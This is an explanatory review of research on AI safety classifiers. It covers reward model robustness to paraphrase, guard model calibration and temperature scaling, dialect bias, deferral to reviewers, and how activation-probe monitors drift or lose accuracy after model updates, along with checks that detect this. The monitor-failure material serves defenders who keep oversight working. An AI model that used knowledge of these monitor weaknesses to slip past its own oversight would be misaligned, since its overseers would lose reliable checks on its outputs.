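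All ten reward models lost accuracy, in some cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original items no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes. A ranking on the original benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will do best on differently worded text. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the paraphrases and other automatic changes by hand, so some may have altered the meaning, but this can't explain the result for the swapped formats.

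Their remedy resembles the consistency training that Pinneri and Louizos used for guard models. A language model paraphrases each reply in the training data, and the reward model learns to minimise

(r − s)² + α(r − r′)²,

where r is its score for the original reply, r′ is its score for the paraphrase, s is the human score and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the model from simply giving every reply the same score. The table shows accuracy with α set to 10.

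| RewardBench items | Standard: original | Standard: altered | Consistency-trained: original | Consistency-trained: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The remedy lowered accuracy on the original items in every set and raised it on the altered items in every set except safety. In the safety set, altering the items reduced accuracy by less than before, but only because the reward model's accuracy on the original items was already lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lack of dedicated safety examples in the training data may be the reason.

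Consistency training looks better on paraphrased safety items alone. The standard model lost 11.8 points, falling to roughly 73%, while the consistency-trained model lost 3.9 and fell to roughly 75%. A simpler method, which adds the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human scores, lost 2.4 points and ended at about 77%.

Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to select chatbot replies and train on them. The consistency-trained model led to better replies in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. Llama 3 70B judged the replies and had also written the paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing. Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies it to reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

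### Whether an arbitrary verdict wrongs anyone

Suppose a developer replaces a filter with another that has the same error rates. Some harmless posts that the first filter blocked will now pass, and an equal number that used to pass will be blocked. Since the number of harmless posts blocked is unchanged, it isn't obvious that anyone has grounds to complain about the choice of filter.

Gomez and colleagues argue that people whose posts are blocked can object. They draw on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states and only indirectly affects companies. On their reading, a restriction on speech must follow a rule and be open to challenge, and a random seed is not a reason anyone could give or contest. They add that an error against one person is no less serious because it removed an error against someone else. These people can't discover the problem,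 because it appears only when someone compares several models. Gomez and colleagues consider the process unjust even if the verdict is right.

One reply is that any rule for borderline cases must draw a line somewhere. A speed limit of 50 could just as well have been 52, but that doesn't wrong a driver fined for doing 51. This is a good reply for texts that people disagree about. A vote of three human raters on such a text is also close to random, so replacing the classifier with people would not remove the arbitrariness.

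The comparison is weaker because drivers know the speed limit and can keep to it, while nobody can state the rule that separates the posts blocked under one seed from those blocked under another. The reply covers only borderline texts, but the classifiers also disagreed on texts that annotators had judged unanimously.

If a filter blocks a clearly harmless post, the error itself wrongs the author. It adds little to the complaint that an equally accurate filter would have passed the post, because that filter would have blocked someone else's harmless post. But it does show that the developer could have found the doubtful cases by training a second classifier and sending disagreements to human reviewers. For the ToxiGen versions, reviewers would have had to check about 8% of texts, on test sets designed to be difficult. A developer who had the resources to run this check and skipped it has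 a weaker excuse for the errors it would have caught. The check would still miss the errors that both classifiers make, which were about three quarters of each version's errors on ToxiGen.

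## Whether a guard model's confidence can be trusted

Developers can find doubtful verdicts by running a second classifier, but using the guard model's own confidence would take less compute because the model already calculates it. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a human reviewer. This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

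Liu and colleagues checked the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the models judge both users' prompts and chatbots' replies, and three judge only replies. A model's confidence in a verdict is the probability it assigns to the label it chose, so with two labels it is always at least 50%.

### Calculating the error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

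ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of verdicts in a bin, and N is the total number of verdicts. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. The invented example below has ten verdicts and uses bins of width 0.1.

| Confidence of each verdict | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.58 | 0.55 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
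| 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 | 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the verdicts gives

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.115, or 11.5%.

This model is overconfident in every bin, but the formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so a model that was always right but only 90% confident would have an ECE of 10%. A low ECE also doesn't make confidence useful. If a model gave every verdict with 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong verdicts.

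### Results for nine guard models

Every model's average ECE was above 10%, which is usually considered poor. WildGuard had the lowest average for prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, 11.4%. The highest averages were 28.5% for prompts and 28.0% for replies. ECE also varied widely between datasets, as these results for four sets of prompts show.

| Guard model | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | XSTest | SimpleSafetyTests |
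|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 29.6% | 20.5% | 32.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9% | 33.4% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Aegis Defensive | 30.2% | 16.4% | 23.5% | 9.7% |
| WildGuard | 33.8% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Some of this variation probably reflects different safety policies. Aegis Defensive, Nvidia's version of Llama Guard, has a much lower ECE than Llama Guard on Nvidia's own Aegis data but a much higher one on OpenAI's data. A model that confidently applies one policy will look overconfident when the labels follow another. This is still a problem for developers, because 95% confidence under one policy may not mean 95% accuracy under their own.

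Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90% on the prompts in WildGuardMix, another of the datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, though they exempt MD-Judge and the two Aegis models, three of the nine in the study. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in this dataset and blocked only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so most of its confident errors were probably harmful prompts it missed.

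Guard models can also be underconfident. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 prompts, all harmful. Llama Guard missed 13 of them, yet its expected calibration error was 32.6%. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could account for at most 13 percentage points of that error. The remaining 20 or so must come from harmful prompts that the model caught with too little confidence.

ECE also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. For WildGuard, it ranged from 9.2% on replies by Qwen to 37.3% on replies by Koala. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on one chatbot's replies have trouble with others, but WildGuard was trained on replies from several chatbots. The comparison is weak evidence because it used only 33 to 69 replies per chatbot, all to jailbreak prompts, and small samples inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 10% by chance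 if 45 replies fell evenly into five bins.

One likely cause of poor calibration on replies is that some guard models judge the prompt instead of the reply, a mistake some DICES raters also made. When Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot replies with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but 16% after an unsafe one. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. The share didn't change for ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging replies.

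### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is to divide a guard model's log-odds by a constant, the temperature, which some guard models already let developers set by hand. Temperature scaling chooses the constant from data:

1. Run the guard model on a small set of labelled texts and record the log-odds of "unsafe" for each one, which is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe".
2. Divide all the log-odds by a trial temperature T and convert the results back into probabilities.
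3. Repeat this for other values of T and keep the one that makes the correct labels most probable, measured by the average negative logarithm of their probabilities.

Log-odds of 4 correspond to a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98%. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of T = 2 reduces them to 2 and the confidence to 88%. If the model is right on 88% of texts with this score, its confidence now matches its accuracy.

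Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. It therefore never changes a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, although it can at other thresholds.

Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. Average ECE on replies fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine models. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, presumably because that model was not overconfident to begin with. On prompts, only Llama Guard's average changed by more than a point, falling from 28.5% to 26.3%, and most of that drop came from XSTest itself.

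Temperature scaling worked better with labelled texts from the same dataset as the test data. When Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, the ECE of Llama Guard 3 on that dataset's test prompts fell from 20.5% to 16.4%. The temperature chosen on XSTest lowered it by only 0.1 points. On replies, the WildGuardMix temperature lowered the model's ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the XSTest temperature raised it to 13.0%.

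Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't fix instability or a dialect gap there. For the harmless image prompt about an unmade bed, a temperature of 2 would move NSFW-T's score from 0.07 to 0.22 in mainstream American English and from 0.69 to 0.60 in AAE. The difference would shrink from 0.62 to 0.38, but the filter would still block only the AAE version. Temperature scaling can also bring the scores of rewordings closer together without removing any of the flips between their verdicts. Consistency training changes the model itself, and Pinneri and Louizos report that it also improved calibration.

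### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. It starts from the idea that a guard model should have no preference between "safe" and "unsafe" when a text has no content, and it treats any preference as a bias to remove:

1. Give the guard model its usual instructions with a blank input, such as a single space, and record the probability of each label.
2. For a real text, divide the probability of each label by that label's probability for the blank input.
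3. Rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.

Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of "safe" and therefore 9.5% of "unsafe". Suppose a real prompt gets 80% and 20%. Dividing these by the blank prompt's probabilities gives 0.80 / 0.905 = 0.88 and 0.20 / 0.095 = 2.11, which rescale to 0.30 and 0.70, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. After this adjustment, the filter passes a prompt only if the model originally gave "safe" a probability above 90.5%.

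Correcting for the probabilities a model gives a blank prompt lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. This may be because the method treats a lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt as bias, when a blank prompt really is harmless. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction made it label any prompt unsafe unless "safe" had a probability above 99.5%. Its results are consistent with labelling almost everything unsafe, since its ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two datasets with only harmful prompts and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where most prompts are harmless.

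When the models classified replies, contextual calibration helped only two of the nine and raised MD-Judge's expected calibration error (ECE) from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the longer input, because a blank input is a worse guide to a model's bias when the real input contains both a prompt and a reply.

### Two groups with opposite errors

Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration separately for different groups of speakers, and good overall calibration can hide large errors within groups. In an invented example, a guard model labels 200 texts unsafe, each with 80% confidence.

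| | Mainstream | AAE | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled unsafe | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Actually harmful | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| ECE | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated overall because it is underconfident on mainstream texts and overconfident on AAE texts by the same amount. A developer could correct this with a separate temperature for each group. Confidence of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so dividing by a temperature of 0.63 would raise confidence on mainstream texts to 90%, and dividing by 1.64 would lower it on AAE texts to 70%. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still block the same 30 harmless AAE texts. The correction helps only if the filter treats 70% confidence differently from 90%, for example by sending verdicts below 75% to a reviewer.

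Calibrating by group requires labelled texts from every group. With 100 texts in a confidence bin and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is 8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,500 texts per bin for each group. Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer texts, as the test with 100 examples suggests, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

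The labels also have to be fair to each group. If raters mistake harmless AAE for abuse, the model will look better calibrated on AAE than it is. The filter also needs a group label for each new text. It would have to estimate the dialect from the wording, which would introduce new errors, and some users might object to being sorted this way. An audit is easier because only the test texts need group labels.

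A guard model that is perfectly calibrated within each group can still have different false-positive rates across groups. Suppose a calibrated model gives every text a score of either 0.2 or 0.8, and a filter blocks those at 0.8. In group 1, 50 of 100 texts score 0.8, so the filter blocks 10 of the group's 50 harmless texts, or 20%. In group 2, only 20 of 100 texts score 0.8, and the filter blocks 4 of 68 harmless texts, or 6%. The rates differ because group 1 has more harmful and risky-looking texts, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

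### Guard models that are almost always certain

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make their confidence less informative. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one such model, GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both images and text, were at 0 or 1. Na also built ResponseGuard, a guard model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

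When a guard model's scores are all at the two extremes, a developer has almost no choice of threshold. Suppose 5% of harmless texts and 80% of harmful texts score exactly 1. A filter that blocks only texts scoring 1 has a false-positive rate of 5%, and any higher threshold would block nothing. Many companies need a rate closer to 1%, so that the filter rarely interrupts ordinary users. When Na held GuardReasoner-VL to that rate, it kept only about 10% of its recall.

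Averaging the verdicts from several chains of reasoning would probably produce few intermediate scores for GuardReasoner-VL, because generating a new chain changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Na tested only this reasoning guard, so others may have more useful scores.

Lek and colleagues measured the overconfident-error rate, which is the share of all texts on which a guard model is wrong with confidence above 90%. Two hypothetical guard models show why ECE is not enough. Model A gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence and gets 70 right, while model B gives 100 with 99% confidence and gets 89 right. Both have an ECE of 10%. Sending every verdict with confidence of 90% or less to reviewers would catch all 30 of model A's errors but none of model B's 11.

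Lek and colleagues also built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-probabilities serves as the log-odds of "unsafe". Every word in the text can affect this score, whereas an ordinary guard model learns from a single label per text and may rely on a few suspicious words. Lek and colleagues found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse an ordinary guard model's verdict.

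LLaDA-Guard had both a low expected calibration error (ECE) and a low overconfident-error rate. Its ECE averaged 8.8% over seven datasets, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Models with similar ECEs can still differ widely in their confident errors. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct label was 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.50 for NemoGuard. On this measure, an error made with 99.9% confidence scores 6.9 and one made with 60% confidence scores 0.9, so Llama Guard 4 probably made more errors with extreme confidence.

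ECE figures from different papers should not be compared, because they can differ widely even for the same model and test set. Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. The gap is wider for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation set, where Lek and colleagues report 28.8% and *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Lek and colleagues counted the model's "controversial" label as unsafe, and a different treatment of that label could explain much of the difference.

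### Sending uncertain verdicts to review

A guard model can avoid many errors by deciding only the cases on which it is confident and deferring the rest to a person or a stronger model. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% when Na set aside the half on which it was least confident. However, half is a lot to review, and a company would normally want to choose the share in advance.

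Pham and colleagues tested whether such a choice holds up when the format of the input changes. They started with 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several forms, such as a user's prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on these versions, with an added penalty for poor calibration. The penalty compares the model's confidence on one version of a case, c, with the average probability r that it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case:

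penalty = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If the model is 95% confident about a prompt but assigns the correct label an average probability of only 70% across the prompt's other forms, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.20², or 0.008. The penalty for underconfidence of the same size is half as large, because a reviewer can deal with an uncertain verdict but may never see a confident error.

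For the deferral test, Pham and colleagues used held-out cases from their own dataset to choose a confidence threshold at which the model would decide at least 80% of them itself. They then applied the same threshold to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. F1 in the table covers only the cases the model decided.

| Benchmark | Decided, without penalty | Decided, with penalty | F1, without penalty | F1, with penalty |
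|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

On ATBench, a company that planned to review 2,000 of every 10,000 cases would have had to review about 6,600 without the penalty and about 2,700 with it. A model update can similarly invalidate a carefully chosen threshold.

Pham and colleagues take these results as evidence that the penalty makes confidence more useful. The penalty clearly made the workload more predictable, but the F1 scores are harder to interpret because the model without it decided fewer and probably easier cases. A fairer comparison would have both models decide the same share of cases. On PolicyGuardBench, the penalised model scored 64.8 on all cases and 67.2 on those it decided, so setting aside a fifth of the cases barely improved its score. With an ECE of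 only 10.0% on that benchmark, the model was fairly well calibrated, but its confidence did little to identify its errors, as with the model that gives 70% confidence every time.

Outside developers often can't see a commercial guard model's confidence. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) therefore trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is right, given the text and the verdict. They tested on each of 13 datasets after training on the other 12, which imitates a change in the kind of text a filter receives.

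The confidence estimates were poorly calibrated on the unfamiliar data. Even the best combination of models had an average expected calibration error of 20.6%. The estimates were more useful for ranking verdicts, because verdicts with higher estimates were right more often. The most accurate of the three guard models was right on only 69% of texts on average. By keeping only the verdicts with the highest estimates, Faulkner and colleagues could accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard model, with an error rate of 10% or less.

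These cut-offs come from checking the test labels afterwards, which a developer can't do for unlabelled text. Confidence may rank verdicts usefully without showing where to set the cut-off. The developer would have to label a fresh sample of the filter's own traffic to find it. Many of the 13 datasets also consist of deliberate attacks, so the shares could be quite different for ordinary messages.

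Deferral could also change how a dialect gap affects people. In the example with two groups, a rule that accepted any verdict with at least 75% confidence would leave all 30 harmless AAE texts blocked, because the model's confidence in those verdicts is 80%. Calibration by group would lower that confidence to 70%, so all 100 AAE texts labelled unsafe would go to reviewers, who could release the 30 harmless ones. No mainstream texts would go to review, so the 10 harmless mainstream texts would stay blocked. AAE speakers would wait for a decision more often, and they would benefit only if the reviewers understood the dialect.

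## A fixed threshold after the underlying model is updated

A threshold that a developer sets using labelled traffic suits only the model that produced the scores. After an update to that model, the same text can get a different score even though the threshold has not changed.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found such a change in Perspective. They rescored about 99,000 sentence openings whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number scoring above 0.5 had fallen by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Some changes were clearly corrections, such as the drop from 0.78 to 0.02 for "Are you developing an IoT product". Even so, a website with a threshold of 0.5 would have gone from blocking 22% of these texts to blocking 12% without changing its settings.

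Researchers who reused old scores had a similar problem. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective rated their output toxic. Rescoring the output changed the rank of 24 models and moved one from 35th place to 23rd, although the benchmark was only about six months old. Jigsaw had said it could not announce every update, and customers could not go back to an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it regularly. A website could do the same to detect changes in its filter.

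### A probe with a 1% threshold

Developers who run their own classifier at least know when they update it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens if they update the language model but not the linear probe that reads its internal states. Each test had three steps:

1. They ran the original model on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and averaged its internal states over the tokens of each prompt. They then fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, using the layer of the model where this worked best.
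2. They scored other harmless prompts and set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, this puts the threshold near the tenth-highest score.
3. They replaced the model with its update, kept the probe and threshold, and scored a further set of harmless and harmful prompts with both versions of the model.

A threshold based on ten prompts depends on which ten are used, so Shire and Kim split the harmless prompts between steps 2 and 3 in 1,000 different ways and averaged the results.

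The experiments used 16 pairs of published models with up to nine billion parameters. Two pairs were also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells. In the nine cells of Phase 1, most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. In the nine cells of Phase 2, the updates were new releases of instruction-tuned models or single steps in the training that produces them.

Shire and Kim counted a probe as stricter if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as laxer if the rate fell by at least half. In Phase 1, eight of the nine probes became stricter. In Phase 2, two became stricter, one became laxer and six met neither criterion. The table shows a selection.

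| Update | Phase | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
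| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuning | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first fine-tuning to DPO | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) Recall also doubled, so a developer who checked only for missed harm would have thought the probe had improved. In the fourth row, the probe blocked almost no harmless prompts after the update but missed 64% of the harmful ones, up from 26%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cells.

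Prompt format also differed between the phases, so the difference between their results doesn't show that turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one is the riskier kind of update. In Phase 1, the instruction-tuned models received bare prompts, without the markers that normally show where a user's turn begins, so the 15.12% comes from a model reading text in an unusual format. In Phase 2, these models received the normal format, but for both probes that became stricter, the format also changed with the update. When Shire and Kim had the Phase 2 probes read only the last position of the prompt, three became laxer and none became stricter. They also chose new layers for the probes in that test, so it doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that the direction of the change is hard to predict.

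### Why AUROC barely changed

AUROC depends only on how harmful prompts rank against harmless ones. Suppose four harmless prompts score −2, −1, 0 and 1, and three harmful ones score 0.5, 2 and 3. There are 12 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of them, so AUROC is 0.92. A filter that blocks scores of 1.5 or more blocks none of the harmless prompts and two of the three harmful ones.

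Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC the same, so if an update adds 1 to every score, AUROC is still 0.92. But the harmless prompts now score −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the filter blocks one of the four. It also blocks all three harmful prompts.

A small shift in scores can greatly change the share of harmless prompts that are flagged. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, so about 15% of harmless prompts are flagged. An update that lowered every score by about 0.9 standard deviations would reduce the rate from 1% to 0.06%, roughly as in the fourth row of the table.

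The same shift has a smaller relative effect on a looser threshold. With a 5% target, a shift of 1.3 would raise the false-positive rate to about 37%, or seven times the target, compared with 15 times for a 1% target. This fits Shire and Kim's results when they repeated the test at 5%, where five probes became stricter and one became laxer. But a looser threshold is not safer, because the shift adds 32 percentage points of false positives at 5% and only 14 at 1%.

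Their own explanation, the two-moment model, also allows the spread of the scores to change. With μ for the average score of the harmless prompts, σ for the standard deviation, and 0 and 1 for before and after the update, it predicts

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀.

It applies this to the actual scores and counts how many are at or above the threshold, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. A change in spread can matter as much as a shift. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations alone would raise a 1% rate to about 6%. If the spread also grew by half, the rate would be about 15%.

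Shire and Kim tested the two-moment model on 63 combinations of update and layer in Phase 2. They committed their predictions to their own repository before any scores existed. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate in 90% of the combinations, compared with 73% for a shift alone. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had hardly moved. In the 22 cases where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model came within the same factor in 77% and a shift alone in 41%. The model needs the average and spread of the new scores, so it can explain a change after the update but can't forecast one.

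### Checks after an update

Shire and Kim compared several ways to notice a bad threshold without collecting new labels:

- A ranking check rescores old labelled prompts and raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. They took these limits from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*
- A distribution check uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to ask whether the stored harmless prompts' scores before and after the update could come from the same distribution.
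- An estimated-rate check takes the average and standard deviation of the same scores, before and after, and uses a bell curve to estimate the share above the threshold. It raises an alarm if the estimate has at least doubled or halved.
- A direct count of the stored harmless prompts above the threshold uses the same limits but no bell curve.

The next table covers 156 combinations of update and layer in Phase 1. On average, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half in about 103 of them.

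| Check | Bad thresholds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1.9% | 0% |
| Distribution | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 11.4% |

The ranking check caught two of the 103 bad thresholds. The distribution check caught nearly all of them but also raised about 24 false alarms, presumably because it responds to any change in the scores, including changes too far below the threshold to matter. The other two checks measure what the developer cares about, and each raised only five or six false alarms.

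Even a direct count is sometimes wrong because it relies on so few prompts. If the true rate doubles to 2%, a developer would expect 20 of 1,000 stored prompts above the threshold, but chance could easily make it 16 or 24. When the true change is close to a doubling, the count will therefore often be wrong about whether the rate has doubled. The 156 combinations also come from only seven updates, so these percentages may not hold for other models.

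Comparing the models' internal states directly was no more informative. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a standard measure of their similarity was at least 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

### Re-setting the threshold

The developer can correct the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. In all nine Phase 1 cells, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The developer needs the prompts themselves because their scores from the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

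Re-setting the threshold doesn't restore recall to any particular level. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, recall was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it and 35.1% with the new threshold. The new threshold removed the extra false positives, and the apparent improvement in recall disappeared with them.

Recall can't be measured on harmless prompts alone. Suppose that harmful prompts score 2.5 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts then gives a recall of 57%. If an update narrows the gap to 1.5 standard deviations, re-setting the threshold keeps the false-positive rate at 1%, but recall falls to 20%. Detecting that drop requires labelled harmful prompts. A developer who kept some from the original tests can rescore them without paying for new labels.

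An average false-positive rate can also hide a change for one kind of harmless prompt. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. When Phi-3 mini was updated to Phi-3.5 mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged the XSTest prompts more than twice as often. Neither counting false positives on ordinary prompts nor using those prompts to reset the threshold would have corrected this.

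The same could happen with dialects, which Shire and Kim did not test. If 5% of the stored prompts are in AAE, a threshold that blocks 6.7% of those and 0.7% of the rest still meets an overall target of 1%. A developer would need a separate set of harmless AAE prompts to check for this, because a stored set of 1,000 would contain only 50, which is too few to measure a rate near 1%.

### Updates that damage the ranking

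Some updates make a probe worse at separating the two classes, as well as shifting its scores. Duan tested probes for four kinds of content on two models, with 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes for harmful prompts fell between the most and least affected. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with AUROC falling by 8 to 10 points after small models were fine-tuned to refuse requests and no comparable drop from quantisation alone.

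The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the old probes did worse mostly because they used the wrong direction in the models' internal states.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B nine times with LoRA, and average AUROC never fell by as much as 0.05. They could not explain the difference from Duan's results. The choice of layer may partly explain it, since Duan included six fixed layers and Shire and Kim used the layer where each probe worked best. At other layers, some of their Phase 1 probes lost up to 0.11.

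Their fine-tuning runs also suggest that safety training can raise a safety probe's false-positive rate. After 25 steps, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmless prompts had moved towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They did only one run for each dataset and length of training, so some of the gap could be chance.

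Duan proposes a way to repair damaged rankings without labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new internal states to the old ones, and gives the mapped states to the old probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, under a fairly lenient standard that counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70.

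A map that restores the ranking may still leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 tests (the 18 cells and their nine fine-tuning runs). The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind and in 13 with the other. A developer who uses such a map should therefore count false positives afterwards, and probably adjust the threshold too.

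### When the traffic changes instead

Testing with stored prompts can detect a change in the model but not a change in what users write. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to detect changes in user prompts without labels. They trained two probes on a guard model's internal states to estimate the chance that a verdict is wrong, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. An alarm goes off when verdicts that look doubtful become more common and stay that way.

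In a test on Llama Guard 3, researchers gradually added a category of harm that was absent from the probes' training data. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up about 12% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing had changed.

An alarm doesn't show the correct verdicts, so repairing a probe requires new labels. In this experiment, a language model provided them. Retraining the probes met the acceptance standard in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. But the standard allowed recall to be five percentage points lower than before the change, and retraining improved recall in only 44 of the 79. In some of the other 35, the probe may have met the standard before it was retrained.

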